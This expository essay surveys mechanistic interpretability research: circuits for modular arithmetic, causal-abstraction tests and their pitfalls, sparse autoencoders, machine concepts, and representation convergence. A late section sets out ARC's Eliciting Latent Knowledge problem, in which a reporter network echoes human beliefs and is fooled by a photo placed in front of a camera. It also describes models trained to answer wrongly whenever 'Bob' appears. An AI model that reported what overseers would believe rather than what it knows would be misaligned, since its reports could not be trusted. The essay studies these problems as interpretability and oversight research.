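A good fit doesn't show that the network depends on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of it. They measured the effect by the loss, a penalty that is zero if the network gives the right answer a probability of 1 and grows as that probability falls. Guessing uniformly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

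| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units with formulas, each using one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only what the units send to the ten patterns | 0.00000012 |
| Remove what the units send to the ten patterns | 5.27 |

Keeping only the parts that the explanation mentions made the network slightly more accurate, and removing them made it do worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

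Nanda and colleagues also used the mapping to study how the network had learned, which they had not relied on to find the mapping. The network quickly memorised its training examples but failed on the rest until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when it suddenly began to get nearly all of them right. The researchers tested earlier versions of the network using only the five frequencies and found that the trigonometric method had been growing gradually since about the 1,400th pass. The sudden improvement came later, as training removed what the network had memorised.

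### A second method for the same sums

Not all neural networks do modular addition the way Nanda and colleagues described. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add numbers modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, and the other was modified so that attention always gave the two numbers equal weight. Both represented the numbers as points on circles, but only the standard one used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock.

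The other method, called the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock, the midpoint is at 210 degrees, half the sum of 270 and 150. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is at 30 degrees, directly opposite. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the line through these two positions, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in. This is easier for such a network because it takes something like an absolute value, which simple units can easily compute, and doesn't require multiplying one input by the other.

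The Pizza method can't distinguish between pairs of opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 3 gives 12 and 10 + 4 gives 2, but both pairs have the same midpoint. A clock with 59 hours has no exactly opposite numbers, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints close to the centre and give a weak signal. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

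The score of the right answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are if the network uses the Pizza, but not if it uses the Clock. After Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the network with equal attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, although the network wasn't using the Clock. Someone who tested only the Clock formula might have thought it roughly described what the network was doing.

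*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both methods as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. Describing them as two different methods can also be right, because two networks can share an algorithm at one level of detail and differ at a finer one.

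### What the researchers already knew

Nanda and colleagues knew the network's task because they had trained it. Someone who didn't know the task could have worked it out by trying all 12,769 sums and looking at the answers. Understanding the network without the mathematics would have been much harder, because the embeddings look like 113 lists of arbitrary decimals until someone thinks of describing them as waves.

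Networks trained to multiply on a clock face show that understanding a computation can depend on having the right concept. Earlier researchers looked for waves in these networks and found every frequency, which suggested that the networks used a different and less comprehensible method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they found every frequency because they used a version of the Fourier transform that suits addition. With the version that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies remain, and it becomes clear that the network uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition.

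On a clock with seven hours, for example, the powers of 3, starting from 3<sup>0</sup>, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Since 6 is 3<sup>3</sup> and 4 is 3<sup>4</sup>, their product is 3<sup>7</sup>. The powers repeat every six steps, so this is the same as 3<sup>1</sup>, or 3. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 6 times 4 is 24, which is three more than a multiple of 7. If we arrange the numbers around a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, we can again multiply them by adding their angles.

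The earlier researchers knew the network's goal, but that didn't help them see this. They needed a concept that mathematicians had used for centuries but no one had applied to these networks. In such cases, the difficulty is choosing the right human concept. A network might also use concepts that no human has.

### Swapping a value between two runs

To test what part of a network stands for, we can change it so that it stands for something else and check whether the output changes accordingly. This is more precise than removing the part, which shows that it matters but is a crude test of what it stands for. Suppose a network takes three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and outputs (*a* + *b*) × *c*. Someone proposes that it first computes *a* + *b*, stores the sum in certain units, and then multiplies it by *c*.

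For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the sum should be 5 and the output 20. For the inputs 6, 1 and 9, the sum should be 7 and the output 63. The experimenter runs the network on the second set of inputs and records the activations of the units in question. Then they run it on the first set, but overwrite those units with the recorded activations. If the explanation is right, the network should now output 28, as though the sum were 7 and *c* were still 4. This is called an interchange intervention.

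If the output is still 20, the units don't carry the sum or the rest of the network doesn't use them. If it is 63, they probably carry everything about the second set of inputs. The test can also distinguish methods that normally give the same answers. A network might instead compute *a* × *c* and *b* × *c* separately and add the results. These products are 8 and 12 for the first inputs, and 54 and 9 for the second. Swapping the first product should give 54 + 12 = 66.

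The simple calculation is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on its variables have the same effect as the corresponding interventions on the network. Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these interventions for which the network's output matches the calculation's output.

A network may not store the sum in separate units. Suppose one unit holds the sum plus *c* and another holds the sum minus *c*. For the first inputs they hold 9 and 1, and for the second 16 and −2. Overwriting either unit alone would change both the sum and *c*. But the average of the two units is the sum, and half their difference is *c*, so the experimenter can change the sum from 5 to 7 and keep *c* at 4 by setting the units to 11 and 3. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses distributed alignment search, a training procedure that looks for such combinations automatically.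 It concludes that the language model Llama handles cyclic concepts, such as months, by ordinary base-ten addition. One might have expected Llama to move around a circle instead, like the network of Nanda and colleagues.

The combinations in my two-unit example are easy to find by hand, but those in a real network may involve thousands of units. So the experimenter uses a program to search for a mapping that passes the test, and a sufficiently flexible program may find one even if the explanation is false.

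### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on the mapping, almost any network can be aligned with any algorithm for its task. Their theorem assumes that the network solves the task and has enough parts to match the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, and that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input. For each possible output, every layer must also have some state that leads to it.

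The toy calculation shows roughly why this is enough. Suppose the network computes *a* + *b* first, but someone claims that it computes *a* × *c* and *b* × *c*. Since the activations identify the inputs, a complicated mapping can recover 2, 3 and 4 from them, calculate the products 8 and 12, and label these as values the network stores. When the experimenter replaces 8 with 54, the mapping has to supply activations that make the network output 66, and it can look these up because they exist. The network then passes the test for a method it doesn't use, much as the bookshelves seemed to factor 91 only because someone had already factored it.

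Sutter and colleagues then checked whether a training procedure would find such mappings in practice. One of their tasks used sentences like "Anna and Ben found a pear, and Ben gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, recording which of the two names is repeated. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published versions from every stage of training. The two smallest models tested never learned the task. Yet a flexible mapping could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the accuracy was 100% even for untrained models with random weights.

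The results were less extreme in a small network that compared pairs of inputs, where flexible mappings reached over 80% accuracy when the weights were random. For one of the three algorithms tested, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their mappings weren't powerful enough in that case. The theorem shows that a suitable mapping exists but doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it.

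The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping, for example to a linear one. A linear mapping can form weighted sums of activations, like the average in the two-unit example, but it can't multiply *a* by *c* or look up an answer. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear mappings did well only once the model had begun to learn the task, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings, which sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. There is also growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss.

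*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear mappings can also mislead, because some combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable the researcher is looking for. A somewhat more flexible kind of mapping even made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, though gender has no such effect in English ("he runs" and "she runs" use the same verb form). The paper still recommends trying more flexible mappings on difficult tasks when simple ones fail, because a feature may be real but stored non-linearly.

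### Many explanations of one network

Even when a network is small and the test is strict, many explanations can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if the first is true and the second false. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either is true. The two methods always give the same answer but have different intermediate results. When the inputs change from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1, the intermediate results stay the same in the first method and swap in the second.

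The network was small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations in which every unit consistently acted as a logic gate, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swaps would match them. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

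A network with so few possible inputs offers few chances to expose a wrong explanation, but in their tests the problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced that number, but only up to about four gates. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

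Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can pass the same tests. If someone only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that allows this may be good enough. But the explanations could give different predictions about a change that nobody has tried yet. Finding out which method the network actually uses requires a test that the other explanations would fail. The usual tests omit one of causal abstraction's original requirements, that an explanation cover all the network's states, with a reason given for anything left out. Adding this requirement might rule out many of the competing explanations.

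Two networks that behave identically may also need different explanations. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 networks that read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. All 30 were right every time. The researchers looked for the smallest set of units in each network that carried this information. A set qualified if swapping its units had the predicted effect more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

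### Familiar concepts in random networks

So far the researchers had a particular explanation in mind. Another approach is to let a program suggest the concepts. A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that is proposed to stand for something, and a network may have many more features than units if only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to find them. It learns a large collection of patterns *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum

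*x* ≈ *z*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

in which nearly all the amounts *z* are zero. Researchers then look at the texts for which a pattern is active and try to say what they have in common. Because there may be tens of thousands of patterns, they usually ask a language model to write the explanations. They score an explanation by whether a language model can use it to tell which words activate the pattern.

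In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tried this on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They also tested the models as they were before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random embedding for each occurrence of a word, including repeats.

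The control scored close to chance, as expected. But the random models often scored similarly to the trained ones, especially among the larger models. So the patterns in a random network can be about as easy to describe as those in a network that writes fluent English.

Heap and colleagues did find that patterns in later layers of the trained models tended to respond to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. In the random models, patterns mostly continued to respond to one word or a few. This makes sense if a random network scrambles its input but preserves information about which word it was. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already in the text or add some of their own, but they don't determine which.

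Wolfram has claimed that we can't understand what a random network computes. These results are compatible with his claim, even though the patterns had understandable explanations. An explanation such as "active on the word *Tuesday*" describes something in the network's input, but it doesn't explain what the network does with the word or why it produces one output and not another. The results don't support the claim either, because nobody in this experiment tried to explain the random network's whole computation. They do show that finding familiar concepts inside a network is weak evidence of having understood it.

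In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They used a trained language model but either fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept its patterns close to a random starting point. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well their patterns could be explained, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. In a test of whether changing a pattern had the intended effect on the model, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

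They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, so that they could check whether the autoencoders found them. In the more realistic version of this test, some patterns were much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder found only 7 to 9% of the true patterns, nearly all of them common ones. Their reconstructions still accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the true patterns. The fourth kind found 43%, and 99.9% when all the patterns were equally common, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

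### Stricter tests

A random network is a useful control for any of these methods. If an explanation fits a random network as well as a trained one, the fit can't be evidence about what training produced. Testing a mapping on new cases is also useful, but the cases have to differ from the training data in a way that would expose memorisation. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on sentences with one set of names. It passed a test on new sentences that reused those names, but its accuracy was low on sentences with different names, apparently because it had learned what to do with particular names.

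The new cases also need to include interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) examines networks that read handwritten digits and pass on yes-or-no signals, such as whether a digit is at least 5. It proves that someone who only watches such a network can't reliably work out its internal logic, however long they watch. For any explanation they choose, some network fits everything they observed, but they would wrongly predict the results of at least 36% of interventions on it.

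Interventions can rule out wrong explanations. The researchers began with 64 candidates and discarded those that made wrong predictions. If the true explanation is among the 64, those left are guaranteed to predict the remaining interventions correctly. But unlike language models, these networks were built so that their signals would be easy to locate and change, and they had a complete list of candidate explanations.

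*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) combines several safeguards against contrived mappings. It requires different variables to correspond to separate parts of the system, penalises explanations that ignore real causal influences, and changes several parts at once to catch effects that single changes would miss. According to the paper, these measures reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

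Many researchers would also prefer the simplest explanation that passes. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes a version of this rule based on description length, which is close to Freeborn's test of compression. Preferring simplicity would count against a mapping that has to store thousands of answers, but it doesn't always narrow the choice to one explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds that many incompatible circuits remain even after researchers select for both accuracy and small size. It gives an example in which two minimal explanations are mirror images, so neither is simpler.

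It is also unclear what to measure. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) looks for short descriptions of the weights a network uses on each input. It notes that this is only a stand-in for a short description of the computation, and that no general measure of a computation's simplicity exists. Compact proofs come closer to measuring that simplicity, but mostly for very small networks. An explanation's simplicity also depends on the interpreter's vocabulary, as with the discrete logarithms.

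## Concepts a network has and people lack

The multiplying networks were easier to explain because mathematicians already had the concept of a discrete logarithm. A mapping can't include a concept that the interpreter lacks. If a network uses such a concept, the interpreter has to learn it, approximate it with familiar concepts, or leave that part of the network unexplained.

### Missing concepts and alien ones

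Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish concepts that people don't have from concepts that people can't acquire. If *C<sub>M</sub>* is the set of concepts a machine understands and *C<sub>H</sub>* is the set people understand, then *C<sub>M</sub>* \ *C<sub>H</sub>* contains the machine concepts that people lack today. People could learn some of these with effort and a good explanation, as the explorer in the alien ruins could learn about hash tables. An alien concept is one that nobody can effectively translate into human concepts.

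Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that generally intelligent neural networks have "few, or no, alien concepts" that are vital to their behaviour. They think that mechanistic interpretability, the search for causal explanations of what happens inside networks, needs some version of this to be true. In the strong version, people can understand everything that matters for such a system's behaviour, and in the weak version, most of it. Both versions allow people as much time as they need, along with notes, computers and well-chosen explanations. Both cover only systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which they leave undefined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for either version, and invite others to make them precise and then prove or refute them.

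Any universal computer can simulate any other, so by analogy, perhaps any mind above some threshold can explain any other mind of the same class. But a person could simulate a language model by hand without learning which concepts it uses.

Researchers would also struggle to show that a concept is alien, because they can only show that nobody has translated it yet. Davidson thought an interpreter could never have grounds for crediting a speaker with radically different concepts. Researchers who study networks are in a better position than his interpreter, because they can change the activations. If they found a pattern that systematically altered a network's behaviour, and nobody could describe what it stood for, they would have some evidence of a concept that people lack.

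### More clusters than words

Wolfram suggests that networks may have many concepts that people lack. When researchers run many inputs through a network, the activations at a given layer tend to form clusters, which he calls "emergent concepts". He thinks today's networks can easily contain millions of them, most without a name in any language, compared with the 30,000 or so common words in a human language. He doesn't report a count, though. He also asks whether these concepts are useful or are only "incidental examples of compression", which help at just one place in one network.

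Comparing clusters with single words exaggerates the gap, because people combine words. A vocabulary of 30,000 words gives 900 million ordered pairs, though most are nonsense. English has no single word for the smell of a wet dog, for example, but people still have the concept. Wolfram notes that phrases can express an endless range of meanings, and that a larger brain might use single words where we need phrases. So a cluster without a name is not alien if someone can describe it in a sentence or a page.

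Wolfram also describes "interconcept space", which contains the pictures an image generator can produce that lie between the things we have words for. He thinks most possible images are like this. People could form concepts for them but haven't yet.

In his essay on alien intelligence, Wolfram calls a concept robust if it survives translation between minds that work differently inside. He thinks the human idea of excitement might translate to the minds of dogs, but he isn't sure what it could mean for the weather. People can translate more than they used to, including electricity, which they once couldn't make sense of. He expects two brains of similar size in similar surroundings to be able to translate each other's concepts, even if they divide up the colours differently. Translation would be harder if one of them mainly sensed moving fluid, because it might have little use for the idea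 of an object.

### Why different minds might form the same concepts

The AI researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis offers a reason to expect a lot of overlap between people's concepts and a network's. He proposes that in most physical systems, a short summary contains nearly everything about one part that matters to distant parts. He also proposes that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and that many sorts of mind, including neural networks, will learn roughly the same ones.

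A sealed, insulated litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, each with a position and a velocity. Collisions soon scramble these details, but they don't change the number of molecules, their total energy or the volume of the container. Anyone predicting what the air will do an hour later can use its temperature and pressure and ignore almost everything else, whatever the prediction is for. Minds with quite different goals should therefore find the same two concepts useful.

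Wentworth also has a mathematical argument, based on the children's game of telephone. In a sequence of states *X*<sub>0</sub>, *X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub>, and so on, where each state depends only on the one before, the information that *X<sub>n</sub>* carries about *X*<sub>0</sub> can't increase as *n* grows. It also can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. Far enough along the sequence, each state passes on almost all of the information about *X*<sub>0</sub> that remains.

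In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this work and concluded that the theorems didn't yet establish the hypothesis's central claims. An argument about very long chains doesn't show how much information survives over the distances that matter in practice, or that a neural network will represent that information the way people do. The hypothesis is also more convincing for temperature than for concepts such as *bargain*, which depend on what people want.

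Chess provides some evidence that networks and people share concepts. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. But AlphaZero and human players share the rules, the board and the aim of winning, which may lead them to the same concepts. A correspondence alone also doesn't show that the program uses the concept.

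### Do networks agree with one another?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the related Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that more capable networks converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, in training data or in whether they process images or text.

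To test this, researchers can take pictures with captions and give the pictures to one network and the captions to another. For each picture *i*, they list the *k* other pictures that the first network represents most similarly, *N*<sub>*A*</sub>(*i*). They do the same for the captions to get *N*<sub>*B*</sub>(*i*), and count how many items are on both lists. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) defines the score for *m* pairs as

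*s* = (1 / *mk*) · Σ |*N*<sub>*A*</sub>(*i*) ∩ *N*<sub>*B*</sub>(*i*)|.

Huh and colleagues compared language models with image models on 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia. For each pair, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured how much the two lists overlapped. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with image models. The highest score was about 0.16, so the two lists shared between one and two items on average. Lists of ten picked at random from the other 1,023 items would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference.

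*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeats the test with sets of up to a million pairs and finds that the trend weakens as the set grows. A small set may contain only one other lighthouse, so two networks can easily agree on a lighthouse's nearest neighbour. With thousands of lighthouses to choose from, the networks have to agree on much finer details.

Other measures compare all the distances in two networks at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that scores on these measures can rise just because a network is wider or deeper. To correct for this, they checked how high the networks scored when the data was shuffled so that the items no longer matched. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the overlap in near neighbours remained. The distances to those neighbours matched less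 well. For example, two networks might both place *cat* closer to *dog* than to *horse* but differ in how much closer.

A 2025 result looks more impressive. Each network has its own system for representing passages of text as lists of numbers, called embeddings. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from one network's system into another's without having any passage in both. They trained a translator to produce embeddings that another program couldn't distinguish from real ones, to preserve the distances between passages, and to recover the original embedding after translating there and back. For the best pairs of networks, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct embeddings, where 1 means the same direction. In some tests, every one of more than 8,000 translations was closer to its correct match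 than to any other embedding.

This shows that networks trained on similar text can arrange it in very similar ways. But the translator only converts one list of numbers into another, so a person who can't read either list learns nothing about what the numbers mean. Two networks could also share a concept that no person has. Agreement between networks supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture only if human minds tend to arrange the world in the same way. People wrote the text and captions in these experiments, so some agreement with human concepts is likely, but the scores don't measure it.

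### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can also learn new concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues assumed that it prefers one continuation to another because some concept is more present in it, or because it avoids something. They compared the activations *z*<sup>+</sup> along the chosen continuation with the activations *z*<sup>−</sup> along rejected ones, and looked for a list of weights *v* that satisfied

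*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

at every step compared, with as few non-zero weights as possible. Suppose a layer had three activations, with the values 2, 5 and 1 on the chosen continuation and 2, 3 and 4 on a rejected one. The weights 0, 1 and 0 would give scores of 5 and 3 and pass. The weights 0, 0 and 1 would give 1 and 4 and fail.

The researchers first checked a version of the method on concepts that people had already labelled. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the weights ranked new positions correctly 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of concept and the layer.

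To find unfamiliar concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. They then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They kept a remaining concept only if they could reconstruct it better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games. This removed another 27.1% of those remaining, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

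Each grandmaster worked on three or four of the remaining concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

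Together, the grandmasters raised their score from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If they calculated the error from the 13 changes in the usual way, it can't be below 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than their figure suggests. They present the result as a proof of concept and mention that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may also have primed the players to look for strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to check this, but apparently only the student networks had one.

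One concept shows how hard these ideas are to put into words. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later, it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Players usually value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at a total of six, but the advanced pawn had left Black's king exposed, and White was better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

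Schut and colleagues describe the concept but say their description may be incomplete, and they aren't sure exactly what its examples have in common. The grandmasters never received a label or definition, so a player may have learned to use the concept without being able to explain it. That player could still pass it on by showing a friend the same puzzles.

The study shows at most that people can learn some machine concepts. It can't show how many people can't learn, because the researchers deliberately kept the teachable ones. The 97.6% they discarded can't all be counted as unlearnable, since some would have been familiar already or useful in only one position.

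### New words

A new concept is easier to discuss if it has a name. In their 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary*, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people should coin words for machine concepts and teach machines new words for human ones.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this on Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added an invented word to its vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, until requests containing the word produced responses like a set of examples. For one word, the examples were about one sentence long, averaging 1.2, while Gemma normally wrote about 43 sentences. The new word reduced Gemma's average to about two sentences, closing 98% of the gap. Across seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers, new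 words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal responses and the examples. The weakest result was 36%, for long answers.

The researchers then asked Gemma to explain the words. It had only seen examples of their use, but it described the word for wrong answers fairly accurately. The researchers checked such descriptions by substituting them for the new word in requests. Longer descriptions, which a second model had summarised from Gemma's replies, closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first one-word synonym Gemma suggested closed only 25%.

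Some of the synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, made little sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. A description can therefore have the right effect on a machine and still mislead a human reader.

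These tests mostly taught a machine a word for something people already understood. The closest to a machine concept was an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. People can define this, but they probably couldn't recognise such answers by reading them. Gemma produced them 67% of the time when the request used a new word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. The new word gave the researchers control over the concept, but it didn't necessarily show them what those answers had in common.

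### When a translator copies our mistakes

In the 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, described a serious difficulty with training a program to translate a network's concepts for us. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and its network predicts what a camera will show. The owners want to know whether the diamond is still there. They use cases that people have labelled to train a second network, the reporter, to answer from the first network's activations.

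Training could produce a reporter that translates what the first network represents about the diamond, or one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Translating reporter | Imitating reporter | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A thief took it | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
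| A thief took it and put a photograph in front of the lens | Diamond | Gone | Present | Present |

If the training cases are all like the first two, both reporters get every answer right, and the owners can't tell which one they have. If some are like the third, the imitating reporter gets a better score because it repeats the mistakes in the labels. More labels from the same people wouldn't help.

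According to ARC's report, the translating reporter may not be simpler than the imitating one, so training that favors simplicity may not find it. If the first network's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could take a complicated program. Imitation requires only a model of what people believe, which a capable network may already contain. ARC invited solutions in early 2022 and paid out $274,000 for promising ideas, but none solved the problem in the worst case.

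Researchers have had more success with easier cases. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to answer wrongly whenever a question mentioned "Bob". They used simple probes, which compute an answer from weighted sums of the activations. The best kind of probe closed 89% of the gap between questions with and without "Bob", and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. These models still represented the right answers in a form that simple probes could extract, and the answers involved familiar concepts, whereas ARC's difficulty is most serious when the concepts are unfamiliar.

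### Which representations can become words

Another approach is to look for the representations that a language model can itself turn into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. They measured how a small change to the activations *h* at one layer affects the final activations *h*<sub>final</sub>, from which the model chooses its next word. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts, and over the current and later positions in each text:

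*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*.

From *J* they calculated a direction in the activations for every word in the model's vocabulary. A word's direction is active when the model's state would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word at some point. Because of the averaging, the word doesn't have to come next.

In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were typically active at once. They accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the activations but largely determined what the model could report. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of each item into the part along the word directions and the rest. The first part made up only 6 to 7% of the representation. But when they replaced it with the corresponding part of another item's representation,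 that other item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the rest instead, this happened in only 5% of trials.

The model also used information that it wasn't ready to put into words. When it continued a text with short lines, it broke the lines at about the right length, but no number appeared among the active words. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. Moving the active numbers from the forties to the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

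People can have a concept that a model uses but doesn't put into words, such as the length of a line. Many of the features outside the word directions dealt with grammar and similar bookkeeping, which people may also be able to describe.

On the other hand, this method could easily miss an unfamiliar concept. It can only display words in the model's vocabulary, so such a concept would appear as a mixture of familiar words or not at all. After the model had read a list of eight animals, its active words included many other animals, so the category was easy to guess. The words for a less familiar concept might be as misleading as "lack". Gurnee and colleagues accept that their method misses concepts that take more than one vocabulary item to express.

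The method uses no human labels, so it doesn't reward a reporter for repeating human mistakes. But it doesn't fully remove ARC's difficulty. If "diamond" were active in the network that guards the vault, the network could be representing either a diamond on the stand or what the owner is about to see on the screen.

### Learning a concept without adopting its goal

The grandmasters already wanted to win at chess, so their success doesn't show whether a learner has to share a goal. Schut and colleagues do connect concepts with goals, since they looked for concepts that lead to plans with intermediate aims, such as capturing a particular piece, that help to win the game. But in the test, the players only had to find AlphaZero's move. A spectator who hoped AlphaZero would lose could study the same puzzles and learn to predict the queen sacrifice.

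In the teaching stage, training rewarded the student networks for matching AlphaZero's moves, not for winning, and they still improved on new examples. This isn't a clean test of whether understanding requires shared goals, because the students had previously learned chess by trying to win. The invented words are clearer evidence that it doesn't. Hewitt and colleagues understood what their words for flattery and wrong answers meant, though they presumably wanted neither from a language model.

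Sharing a goal can still help someone learn, because it makes them more likely to practise. Few people would study hundreds of chess positions if they didn't care about chess. But the goal helps here by motivating them, and paying them could also do that.

Learning a concept often requires knowing the goal behind it. A botanist could identify every plant in a garden without knowing which ones are weeds, because a weed is a plant the gardener doesn't want there. She could find out by asking about the gardener's plans, even if she disagreed with them.

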